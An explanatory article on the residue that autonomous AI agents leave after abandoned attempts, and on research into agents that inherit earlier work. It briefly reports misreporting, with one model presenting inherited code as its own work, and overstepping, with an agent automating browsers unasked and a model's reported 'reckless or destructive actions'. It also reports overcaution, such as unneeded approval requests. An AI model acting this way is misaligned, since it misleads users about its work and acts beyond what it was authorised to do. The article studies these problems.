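# Cleaning up after abandoned attempts by autonomous AI agents

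## What an abandoned attempt leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop to run commands, edit files, query databases and send requests to outside services. People use agents for programming, system administration and data maintenance. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to one of its models, describes the model as effective on work that takes a person hours, days or weeks. During such a long job, an agent tries approaches and drops the ones that fail.

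When an agent abandons an approach, the files it wrote, the servers it started and the messages it sent remain until someone removes them, and a few cannot be removed. Cleaning up means finding the leftovers, deciding which should go, and removing those without damaging anything else.

### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model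 again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

Sources use "agent" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* counts everything around the model as part of the agent, and Bolin sometimes calls the harness itself the agent. For cleanup, it is useful to distinguish the model from the harness, because the model chooses the actions while the harness executes them, so it could also record or reverse them.

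The most powerful tool is usually the shell, a program that accepts typed commands and can do nearly anything the user's account can do. Some harnesses run the shell inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the one in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Coding agents also work with git, the standard program for keeping a project's history. Git stores saved versions called commits. The working tree is the folder of files as they currently stand on disk, including uncommitted edits.

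Agents work by trial and error because they can't tell whether a change is right until they have made and tested it. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent repairs a failing test by running it, reading the error, searching for the relevant code, editing it and running the test again to see whether the edit worked. Some harnesses go further and organise the work as a search, in which they try several branches, score each one and return to an earlier point when a branch does poorly. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring what agents change, describes such exploration as increasingly common, because a model that samples several plans can learn from the unsuccessful ones.

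Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that when agents only answered questions in text, a harness could undo failed steps by cutting them out of the conversation, because they left nothing else behind. A coding agent can run `rm`, which deletes files, or `pip install`, which adds software, and editing the conversation doesn't reverse either.

### What counts as residue

An abandoned attempt is a series of actions towards the task that the agent stops pursuing and does not build its final result on. Often it is clear only at the end which attempts were abandoned, since a change that began as an experiment can become the solution. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) met this problem in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* when they traced each block of a finished patch back to the step that wrote it. They did not count a debugging edit as surplus if the patch needed it,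 "because the experiment became the fix".

Residue is what remains of the agent's changes after subtracting the result the user asked for, the deliverable. If C is the set of changes the agent made that still persist, and D is the set of changes that make up the deliverable, then

R = C \ D

where R is the residue. A file that the agent created and deleted again never enters C. Nor do other people's changes, which is why a comparison of the machine before and after the work does not yield C: the user, a colleague or a scheduled job may have altered things in the same hours. And C consists of facts about the machine and the services connected to it, whatever the agent's closing message contains. Anthropic applies the same standard when it grades agents. The outcome of a flight booking is whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent has announced that it does.

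Some of the clutter in a project is not residue in this sense. *RepoClean* (2026) is a benchmark about old unused code, which was there before the agent started work. The harness also writes its own files. Claude Code, for example, logs every message, tool call and result under the user's home folder, and copies each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version. Deleting these files would take away the user's means of undoing the agent's edits.

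Unfinished work meant to continue is harder to distinguish from abandoned work. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, a guide to the company's 2025 models, recommends that an agent on a long task keep a `progress.txt` with notes, a `tests.json` with the status of each test and an `init.sh` that starts the servers, all for use in the next session. The same guide offers a prompt that tells the agent to remove temporary files and helper scripts at the end. Someone new to the folder might struggle to tell `init.sh` from a discarded script, since the difference is whether anyone plans to resume the work. Agents that run for weeks have more to preserve, including task ledgers, permissions, credentials and commitments to outside parties (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Always-On Agents*, 2026).

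### The kinds of residue

Scratch files are the most familiar leftovers. Anthropic's guide describes models using Python scripts as a "temporary scratchpad" before saving the final output, and a typical leftover is a script that reproduces a bug and is no longer needed. Edits to existing files are harder to notice. For example, an agent may add logging lines to a module to trace a fault, find the fault elsewhere, and leave the lines in.

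Goel and colleagues concluded that scratch scripts and debug prints almost never survive into successful patches. They examined 6,728 such patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks. Of the 3,987 blocks of code that the patches did not need, only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging. But a patch contains only text changes in a project, so it cannot include a running server or an altered database. The study also covered only runs that solved their task, which leaves out runs where the agent gave up.

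Abandoned attempts can also leave residue in Git itself. An agent may leave behind a branch, which is a separate line of commits, with unfinished work on it. It may also leave behind a stash, which stores uncommitted edits outside the working tree. If an agent stashes the user's edits to get a clean working tree, then changes its approach and never restores them, the user will find them missing from the folder, even though they still exist in the stash.

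Installed packages and changed settings can affect programs outside the project. If an agent upgrades a shared library, another program on the same machine may get the new version too. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected machines and repositories that earlier agents had altered. The leftovers included installed software, a compiled application and running instances of QEMU, a program that emulates an entire computer. The agents had submitted their work as complete, though it failed hidden tests, so these were not strictly abandoned attempts, but they show what an agent's work can leave on a machine. Li and colleagues disregarded build outputs, caches and logs as incidental when selecting their cases.

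An abandoned attempt can leave behind processes, or running programs, that still hold resources. A test server that nobody stopped keeps its port, the numbered address at which it receives connections, and the next server that wants the same port fails to start. A program may also create a small lock file to keep other programs out while it works, and if it stops halfway, the file stays. In *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from faults, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a git task in which such a lock file blocked the recovery. A running process may also keep in memory the contents of files that a rollback has removed.

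Residue is harder to see outside the machine. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans data in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone reverts only the report, the database still contains the new records and nothing on the machine documents them. Cloud resources, such as a server rented for a trial run, cost money until somebody deletes them. An email sent to a customer stays in an inbox the agent can't access.

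An agent can abandon a payment without knowing that it went through. Sah and colleagues describe a subscription renewal for 1,200 in which the payment service completes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout error. If it then gives up on renewing that way, the charge stands, even though the agent's conversation shows the call as failed.

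That conversation is also residue. The log file belongs to the harness, but its text goes back to the model with each new query, including everything about approaches the agent has dropped. After a rollback, the history may describe files and records that no longer exist. According to Guo and colleagues, keeping such a history can mislead the agent, but discarding it loses the evidence of what did not work.

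### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

Sah and colleagues sort the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An effect is reversible if a rollback can return the system to a saved state. It is compensatable if no rollback is available but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if neither works. For example, retracting a message does not make a person who has read it forget it.

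How reversible an action is depends on circumstances as much as on the action itself. Deleting rows from a database is irreversible if no copy exists. *Planarian* places a go-between in front of the database that saves the original rows in the same transaction as the deletion, so the system can offset the same command. Timing matters too, because a message in a queue is recoverable only until it is sent. Current tools can generally undo changes on the user's machine but not changes beyond it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that file edits are reversible, but that its checkpoints don't cover actions on databases, web services and deployments. Users can easily miss this limit because the undo function also rewinds the conversation, which, as Guo and colleagues put it, "does not undo a database update".

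### The earlier state and the state without the attempt

To "undo" an attempt can mean to restore the state that existed when it began, or to reach the state that would exist now had it never happened. The two states are the same when nobody else is at work, and most discussions of rollback do not distinguish between them.

Suppose an agent changes a timeout in a settings file from 30 seconds to 120, and the user then corrects a wrong currency code in the same file. If the agent later abandons its approach and restores the copy from before its change, the timeout returns to 30 seconds, but the wrong currency code comes back too. Without the attempt, the file would have the old timeout and the corrected code. A rollback restores the starting state, which erases anything other people changed in the meantime. To keep their changes, the agent has to reverse only its own, so it needs to know which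 lines it changed.

In their guarantee for *Planarian*, Guo and colleagues assume that no other party affects the part of the remote service that the agent reads and changes. This assumption is reasonable in a private sandbox but does not hold for a database that a whole team uses.

The state that would have existed without the attempt is sometimes not well defined. If the agent set a timeout to 120 and the user then set a second one to 130 to stay above it, removing the 120 leaves a 130 that no longer makes sense, and we can only guess what the user would have chosen otherwise. Compensating for an action doesn't fully restore the state before the attempt or produce the one that would have existed without it. A refund restores the balance, but the account statement now has two entries where there would have been none.

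### The checkout timeout

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a checkout page that times out under heavy load. The agent works in the developer's project folder and has access to the team's shared staging database (a test copy of the live one) and the shop's account with its hosting provider.

The agent first tries a cache because it suspects that price lookups are slow. It installs the client library for Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, and starts a Redis server in the background. It then adds the server's address to a config file, writes a script that simulates many shoppers, and commits the unfinished caching code to a new branch. The timeouts continue, so it switches back to the original branch and turns to the database. It rents a copy of the staging database to measure query times, adds a column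 for precomputed totals to the shared staging database, and opens a support ticket asking the hosting provider to allow more connections. The timeouts still continue, until the agent finds that the checkout code causes them by opening a new connection to the payment service for every item in the basket. It changes two lines so that the code reuses one connection, and the page loads.

Those two lines are the deliverable. Eight other things remain.

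| | Leftover | From the attempt with | Class of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `load_test.py`, a scratch script in the project folder | the cache | reversible |
| 2 | Three lines in `config/app.yaml`, a file that also holds the developer's own uncommitted edits | the cache | reversible, line by line |
| 3 | The git branch `try-cache` | the cache | reversible |
| 4 | The Redis client library in the project's Python environment | the cache | reversible, if its installation changed no other package or a record of the old versions exists |
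| 5 | The Redis server, still running on port 6379 | the cache | reversible |
| 6 | The column `cached_total` in the shared staging database | the database | compensatable: someone can drop the column, but restoring the whole database would erase colleagues' work |
| 7 | The rented copy of the staging database, which costs money by the hour | the database | compensatable: deletion ends the cost, and only a refund offsets the hours already used |
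| 8 | The support ticket with the hosting provider | the database | irreversible once someone at the provider has read it |

The obvious command for cleaning up the config file in this list, `git restore config/app.yaml`, removes both the agent's three lines and the developer's edits. It returns the file to the last commit, which is older than the start of the attempt, and git has no copy of the developer's edits to bring back. OpenAI's instructions to Codex, in the copy that Tech Dev Notes published, warn that the working tree may contain the user's changes and forbid the agent to revert them unless the user explicitly asks.

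A developer who reviews the work with `git status`, which lists changed and new files, will see the repaired checkout file, the config file and the script, but not the other six leftovers.

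## Which leftovers an agent should undo

The developer in the checkout case asked for a page that no longer times out, and got one along with eight leftovers. It seems obvious that the agent should have cleaned up after itself. The reasons are worth spelling out, though, because they also bear on what it should leave alone. The argument for a duty to clean up runs like this:

1. The user authorised a result, and not the by-products of reaching it.
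2. Leftovers cost someone.
3. The agent knows best what it made.
4. So the agent should remove it.

"Should" here refers to a standard for building and judging agents, whether or not a language model can have duties of its own.

### Testing the argument

Agents sometimes use methods nobody asked for. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and telling it to look for the cause in the project's dependencies. Willison left the computer and came back to see the agent open a Firefox window, then a Safari window with a test page from `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files. Willison had not told it to automate a browser.

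Permission to make a test page for an experiment doesn't obviously include permission to leave it there for good, even if anyone who asks for a result accepts the ordinary means of getting it. Scratch files are one such means, and Anthropic told developers in 2025 that they can improve the results of coding agents. A stronger objection to cleaning up is that some users want the scratch work. The developer at the online shop might be glad to have `load_test.py` the next time a page is slow. The developer can delete an unwanted script in seconds, whereas a wrongly deleted one has to be written again. So where a leftover has an obvious further use, the agent should offer it to the user before deleting it.

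The appeal to authorisation also limits what an agent should clean up, since the user didn't ask it to tidy the project. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes cleanup that the task didn't call for as "a suggestion to make at the end, not a change to make". This is compatible with a duty to remove one's own leftovers. Deleting its own scratch script shrinks the agent's total set of changes towards what the user requested, while deleting a colleague's old script adds a change that nobody requested.

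That leftovers cost someone is true of some far more than others. A stray file in `/tmp` costs almost nothing, while a rented database at 2 dollars an hour costs 48 dollars a day. The cost may also fall on people who never dealt with the agent, such as the colleague who finds an unexplained column in the staging database. What matters for the decision is how the cost of leaving something compares with the cost of removing it. Removal is worthwhile if

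L > e + q × H

where L is the expected cost of leaving the thing in place, e is the effort of removing it, q is the probability that removing it is a mistake (because it belongs to someone else or is still in use), and H is the harm if it is.

Suppose leaving a stray script in place will waste two minutes of a colleague's time, and deleting the wrong file would destroy 480 minutes of work. Even if deletion takes no effort, it is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong less than once in 240 times. If the agent instead moves the script to a holding folder, and anyone can retrieve it in five minutes, the move is worthwhile as long as the agent is wrong less than two times in five. An agent that isn't sure should therefore look for a removal it can reverse. For the rented database, the chance of a mistaken deletion (q) is close to zero because the agent created it an hour ago under a name it chose,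 and the loss from leaving it (L) grows every hour.

An agent may lose track of what it made during a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a job nears that limit, many harnesses compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes a compaction service that returns the compacted part in encrypted form, so a developer can't read it to check whether, for example, the list of running servers is still there.

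Summaries that a developer's own program requests can lose information too. Anthropic notes that they can drop constraints, decisions and exact details, and supplies an instruction for the model to preserve any approaches it tried or set aside, with the reasons, and any names and numbers that would be hard to reconstruct. The instruction doesn't require a list of what each approach created. A summary that records that caching didn't help could therefore omit that a Redis server is still running on port 6379.

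The agent never had some of this knowledge. Installing one package can upgrade several others, and a command can start further processes that don't appear in its output. A provenance record is a list, kept during the work, of what the agent created, changed or started, and for which attempt. With this record, which the harness could keep, the agent would at least not have to rely on its conversation for this knowledge.

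The main gap in the argument is that an agent having created something does not make it safe to remove. Even a perfect record shows only where things came from. The developer knows best who is using the Redis server now, even though the agent may know best who started it.

Even an agent that knows exactly what it made can delete the wrong thing, for example by mistyping a path. In an assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which also covers Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

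The argument still supports a narrower duty, which is for the agent to account for everything it left behind. It should remove what it can identify as its own and has good reason to think nobody needs, using a method that affects nothing else, and tell the user about the rest.

### Four rules for the eight leftovers

A developer could turn this into one of several simple rules. The agent could save a checkpoint before it starts, restore the whole system to it at the end and then reapply the two-line fix. It could remove only what it created, which in a shared file means undoing only its own edits. A more cautious rule is to remove nothing without asking. Or the agent could work in a disposable copy of the project, so that the developer takes only the finished fix and discards the leftovers with the copy.

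The table applies each rule to the checkout case. It assumes that the checkpoint covers the project folder and the staging database, that the disposable copy is a sandbox on one machine, and that the agent can still reach the database and the hosting provider from inside the sandbox.

| Leftover | Restore everything | Remove only what you created | Remove nothing without asking | Work in a disposable copy |
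|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `load_test.py` | gone | gone | stays until the developer answers | gone |
| 2. Three lines in the config file | gone, with any edits the developer has made since the checkpoint | gone; the developer's edits stay | stay until the developer answers | never reach the developer's file |
| 3. Branch `try-cache` | gone | gone | stays until the developer answers | gone |
| 4. Redis client library | gone, if the checkpoint covers the Python environment | gone, but packages it upgraded may stay changed | stays until the developer answers | gone |
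| 5. Redis server | keeps running, unless the checkpoint covers processes | stops | keeps running until the developer answers | stops |
| 6. Column in the staging database | gone, with everything colleagues have entered since | gone, if no colleague has started to use it | stays until the developer answers | stays, unless the agent had a private database |
| 7. Rented database copy | keeps costing money | gone | keeps costing money until the developer answers | keeps costing money, unless it expires by itself |
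| 8. Support ticket | stays | stays; the agent can only withdraw the request | stays | stays, unless the sandbox blocked it |

Restoring everything is the worst rule. It can destroy other people's work in two of the eight rows, and it has no effect on the rented database or the ticket. It suits a machine that nobody else uses, but there a disposable copy would do the same job with less trouble.

If an agent asks before cleaning up, it destroys nothing, but the leftovers stay until someone answers. Many agents run unattended, and Anthropic even suggests telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions in the middle of a task. The delay is harmless if the leftover is a script, but expensive if it is a rented database left running over a long weekend. A single question at the end that lists all the leftovers would spare the developer eight interruptions. An agent can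 also ask without stopping. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

With a disposable copy, nobody has to decide whether to delete the five leftovers on the developer's machine, but the other three remain. The copy can also differ from the real project. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex's cloud sessions start from a clone of the repository, which the developer must first push to GitHub. The clone lacks the developer's uncommitted edits to `config/app.yaml`, so a fix that works in the clone might fail on the developer's machine.

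Removing only what the agent created deals with seven of the eight cases, and no other rule does as well. But in three of those seven, the agent first has to check whether the library changed other packages, whether anyone is using the server, or whether a colleague's query now reads the new column. The sensible policy is for the agent to work in a disposable copy where it can, remove its own creations elsewhere, and ask about anything that others may depend on.

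Compensation needs separate permission. Withdrawing the support ticket means sending another message to an outside company, and a refund moves money even when it only reverses the agent's own mistake. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a system prompt for agents that handle payments under which the model never sends or releases a payment or transfer itself, even after a person has approved it. The model prepares the request and a person releases the money. The same text bars the model from sending messages in a person's name without that person's approval, unless the message is identified as written by an assistant. If an agent under these instructions had charged a customer twice, it could draft the refund and the apology, but a person would have to complete the cleanup.

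### Hard cases

If the user and the agent have edited different lines of the same file, the agent should reverse its own changes with a targeted edit. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 is more likely than its predecessor to rewrite a whole text file for a small change, usually with the same result as a targeted edit. But if the user has edited the file since the agent last read it, a rewrite from the older version erases the user's edits.

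Suppose the developer has changed the port number in one of the agent's three config lines. That line is now partly the developer's, and removing it would discard a decision they made. OpenAI tells Codex to read carefully and work with someone else's changes in files it has recently touched, but to stop at once and ask if unexpected changes appear while it is working. Here the agent should ask before removing the line, because the developer's edit suggests that somebody wants the Redis server.

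Packages raise a different problem because a later attempt may rely on what an earlier one installed. Suppose the final checkout fix imports a small networking package that was installed with the Redis library during the abandoned caching attempt. That package is now part of the deliverable. The fix breaks if the agent uninstalls everything from the caching attempt, but if the agent leaves everything in place, the fix works on this machine and fails on the next one, because nobody added the package to the project's list of requirements. The agent can find out whether the fix needs a leftover package by cleaning up before it runs the final tests. Tests run before the cleanup can't show whether the cleanup broke anything.

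Other work may come to depend on a process that the agent started. For example, the developer may have noticed the agent's Redis server on port 6379 and pointed another project at it. The rule that an agent may remove what it created would allow it to stop the server, but the other project would then fail. Before stopping a server, the agent can list the open connections to its port. An open connection from an unfamiliar program is a good reason to leave the server running and tell the developer how to stop it. If there are no open connections, the server may still be in use, since a program may connect only once an hour.

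The data from a failed attempt can be more useful than the code. If a load test showed that caching saved 2 milliseconds out of 9 seconds, the next person who sees that result will know not to try a cache. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 that scratch scripts and quick checks "need not be kept", which is reasonable for something the agent can rewrite in a minute. But if the measurements took six hours on a rented database, the agent should copy the results somewhere durable before deleting the database. The raw files don't necessarily belong in the project folder. The user usually needs the finding and the test conditions, and can decide whether to keep the rest.

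Ownership of changes is harder to judge when two agents work in one repository. OpenAI forbids Codex to revert changes it didn't make, on the grounds that "these changes were made by the user". That reason is false when a second agent made the changes, though the prohibition is still right. The order to stop when unexpected changes appear would halt both agents, since neither expects the other's edits. OpenAI advises against letting two Codex threads, or conversations, modify the same files.

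In a sample prompt for GPT-6.2, OpenAI lets the model create isolated worktrees, extra folders where git checks out a branch of the same repository. Worktrees keep agents' edits apart, but each one must later be removed, and the agents still share the repository's branches and stashes, the machine's ports and the staging database. If two agents need a test server on port 6379, the second may find the first one's server and mistake it for a leftover.

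Finally, a run may end before the agent cleans up. The machine may crash, or the user may close the window. The model may also stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn with a list of what remains, or at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, and does so more often when developers set it to spend less effort. Cleanup left until the end is the step most likely to be missed. The agent could instead clean up each attempt as soon as it drops it, though it may then have to rebuild something if it returns to the idea. For rented resources, the agent can set an expiry date when it creates them, so they expire even if it never runs again.

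The next agent to open the folder may find a script, a branch and a running server that it has no memory of making. The user may have made any of them, so the agent can't assume it should remove them. If the interrupted run left a provenance record showing what it created, the agent can finish the cleanup. Otherwise, it should leave the items in place and report them. In a sample prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly tells the model not to discard unfamiliar files that may be work in progress.

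### What developers tell their agents

Instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic cover only part of this. *System Prompt of Codex*, a third party's copy of OpenAI's instructions from May 2025, tells the agent to create no new branches, to commit its changes and to leave the worktree in a clean state. The agent must also wait for its terminal commands to finish, or terminate them, which deals with at least some stray processes. However, an agent could leave a clean worktree by committing its scratch files along with the fix, because Git counts a working tree as clean when it contains no uncommitted changes.

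OpenAI's 2025 instructions for the terminal version of Codex were more specific. According to the summary in Mintlify's *codex cli*, the agent should check `git status` after the work, revert scratch files and scratch changes, and look through the edited lines for inline comments to remove. These steps would catch `load_test.py` and the config lines in the checkout case, but not the other six leftovers.

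By the end of 2025, the emphasis had moved to protecting other people's work. The prompt that OpenAI publishes for GPT-5.3-Codex began as the default for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025. It bans reverting others' changes. It also forbids `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --`, which discard uncommitted edits, unless the user has requested or approved them. It doesn't mention removing scratch files. Before finishing, the agent must mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled, and give a reason for the last two. An agent that gives up on caching therefore has to explain why, but it doesn't have to report any files it left behind.

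The sample prompts in OpenAI's current guidance for GPT-6.2 encourage the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. They also favour isolated worktrees, which keep some leftovers out of the user's folder. None of them tells the model to delete temporary files or stop the servers it started.

Anthropic has changed its advice on cleanup less. Its line about removing temporary files was optional in August 2025 and still is in the December 2026 edition of its guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2. Of the eight leftovers in the checkout case, only `load_test.py` clearly falls under that line.

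Anthropic's approach also used to include prevention. Claude Code's system prompt told the model not to write planning or analysis documents unless the user asked, and to work from the conversation instead of intermediate files. Anthropic has since dropped this rule, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). For its newer models, it removed over 80% of the system prompt and now relies more on the model's judgement, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is some evidence that capable models don't need long lists of rules, but it is weaker evidence about leftovers, because a coding evaluation that only tests the finished code would not detect a forgotten server.

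Too much caution can also cause problems. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 occasionally creates git backup branches that nobody requested, so an agent trying to be safe can leave more to clean up. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists asking for unneeded approval and holding back routine work among the problems developers may see. One example would be an agent that asks before deleting a script it wrote two minutes earlier.

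The published instructions can produce that behaviour. *Prompting best practices* contains both the optional line about removing temporary files and the sample prompt for Opus 4.6, which lists "deleting files or branches" among the actions that need the user's confirmation. A developer who copies both into one system prompt tells the agent to delete its scratch files at the end and also to ask before deleting any file. Anthropic advises testing the Opus 4.6 prompt before using it with another model, but the conflict is in the wording, so switching models would not remove it. An exception for files that the agent created during the session, and that nobody has changed since, would resolve the conflict.

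## What happens when leftovers stay

Whether an agent should remove a leftover depends partly on L, the expected harm from leaving it in place. Researchers have measured part of this harm by starting agents in projects and on machines that earlier agents had changed. Evidence about the rest, such as full disks and wasted memory, comes mostly from users' bug reports.

### Starting from another agent's failed work

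The most direct measurement comes from SWE-Residual, the collection of altered machines and repositories that Li and colleagues assembled. They took tasks from two benchmarks: DeepSWE, in which an agent extends a code repository, and Terminal-Bench, in which it works on a whole machine through the command line. Three inexpensive models attempted the tasks, with up to eight hours per attempt. Li and colleagues kept an attempt only if the agent had declared it complete, it failed tests hidden from all agents, and it had made lasting changes. Two reviewers then dropped any attempt that wasn't a coherent effort at the task or whose tests didn't match the request.

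The researchers rebuilt each repository by applying the earlier agent's changes without committing them, so they show up in `git status` like any other uncommitted edits. They rebuilt each machine by replaying the earlier agent's commands and saving the result, including running processes. This produced 198 starting states (165 repositories and 33 machines) from 111 tasks.

Five other models then received the original request and one of these states, without being told about an earlier attempt. Each model also tried the same tasks from a clean start, with the same prompt, harness and budget. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

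| Model | DeepSWE, clean start | DeepSWE, earlier work present | Fall in points | Terminal-Bench, clean start | Terminal-Bench, earlier work present | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 20.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
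| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

Every model did worse when earlier work was present, by 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Most of the earlier DeepSWE work was nearly right. The median repository already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and just over half had no more than three tests left to fix. A good score from a clean start didn't predict a good score with earlier work present, as Gemini and GLM fell from first and second on clean DeepSWE tasks to third and fourth. The Terminal-Bench figures are less precise because they rest on 21 tasks, so a single task moves the clean score by almost 5 points.

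For three of the models, Li and colleagues also looked at only the tasks each model had solved from a clean start. With earlier work present, the models failed between 61.9% and 81.3% of these. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of those failures would probably have occurred on a second clean run too. The drops shown in the table are therefore the safer measure.

### Acceptance bias

Li and colleagues describe a pattern in the failed runs that they call acceptance bias, in which the agent decides what is left to do based on the inherited work, without checking that work against the request. They measured it on DeepSWE, where they could compare the final files and the result of each test.

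Every agent looked at the inherited changes and was free to discard them and start over, but none did. The failed runs kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the earlier agent's lines, depending on the model. In 58.9% to 88.2% of those runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The same models passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests from a clean start, so the tests weren't too hard for them.

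The inherited work also narrowed which files the models edited. In many tasks, the correct solution changes files that the earlier agent never touched. From a clean start, the models changed at least one such file in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs. With earlier work present, they did so in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs, though they often read the files.

In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model could pass from a clean start. It inspected the changes and ran the package's own tests, which passed. It finished after 43 steps without editing any files, and in its closing message it presented the package as its own work.

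Models that kept more of the inherited code generally had larger drops in success rate. Within three of the models, runs that kept more than the median amount had success rates 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points lower than the other runs. This doesn't establish that keeping the code caused the failures, because a run that repairs the fault often has to replace some of the old lines, which lowers the amount kept.

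An agent can notice the fault and still fail. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect in the earlier work and tried to repair it, while three other models did so in at most 2 of 30. Even so, GPT-6-Sol lost 32 points on DeepSWE.

### How far this applies to abandoned attempts

The inherited code in SWE-Residual had been presented as finished, and it is where the solution should be. An agent that abandons its own attempt knows that the attempt failed, so the agent in the checkout case is unlikely to mistake its `try-cache` branch for the solution an hour after giving up on caching. Most of its leftovers are also alongside the solution rather than in its place.

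The findings do apply when that knowledge is lost. Suppose the session crashes while the unfinished caching code is still among the uncommitted changes, and a new agent receives the same request. Like the agents in SWE-Residual, it has the request and some unexplained edits. Those agents' behavior suggests that the new agent will read the caching code, keep it and build on it. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for a failed attempt at the main task that is left in the working tree without a label.

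SWE-Residual doesn't show whether leftovers hinder an agent that remembers making them, whether a stray script or server does any harm, or whether labeling leftovers "abandoned" would work as well as removing them. To find out, researchers could copy a machine when an agent drops an approach, then let agents continue from three versions of it: one with the leftovers, one with the leftovers labeled, and one without them. They could test each version with the same agent and with a new one, on the same task and on an unrelated one.

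Such an experiment should also include partial cleanup. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, found that agents completed tasks at a higher rate after recovering fully from an error, but at about the same rate after partial recovery as after none. If cleanup works the same way, removing only part of a failed attempt may help little. The link between recovery and completion may not be causal, though, because easier tasks make both more likely.

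### Whether it helps to know what happened

Labeling or logging leftovers takes less work than cleaning them up and destroys nothing. Several studies have tested whether agents do better when they know about earlier attempts, and the results conflict.

In the oldest study, from August 2025, Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, then had five other models continue from the failed runs. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports that the models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks in the normal setting and 11.2% when they had to recover. If the normal score covers all of Terminal-Bench, this comparison exaggerates the drop, because the recovery tasks are ones a model had already failed and so are probably harder. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores on the same tasks. Letta also varied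 how much it told the models about the earlier attempt. They did worse than normal when they received only the altered machine, worse still with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list. All of these models are now well behind the current ones.

KC and Budathoki (2026) got the opposite result in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for example after its first edit or after its first response to a failed test. Three models (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral) then took over the same files with either no history, the full log of the earlier agent's actions, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields.

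Each of the three records cut the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%. The full log also raised the share of tasks solved, by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. The summary and the note raised Devstral's share by 9.4 and 10.5 points, but their gains for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

One reason for the disagreement is that Letta passed on only failed attempts, while KC and Budathoki passed on interrupted work, some of it good. At 61 of their 181 interruption points, the code already solved the task, and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral solved a net 27 more cases with the full log than with the files alone, and 11 of these came from code that already worked. The log also helped after the earlier agent had failed a test and made a first attempt to respond. Devstral's success rate there was 19.4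 percentage points higher with the log, since the files alone don't show what the earlier agent tested.

KC and Budathoki also told every new agent to verify the work it inherited and to restart only if the existing changes were clearly wrong. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would have done better by discarding that work.

The quality of the earlier agent also matters. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching models partway through tasks on SWE-bench Verified, either from a weaker model to a stronger one or the reverse. The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The second model always inherited the first one's edits, but the amount of history it received varied. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

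| What the second model starts with | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean start | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| The first model's edits only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| The edits and a summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
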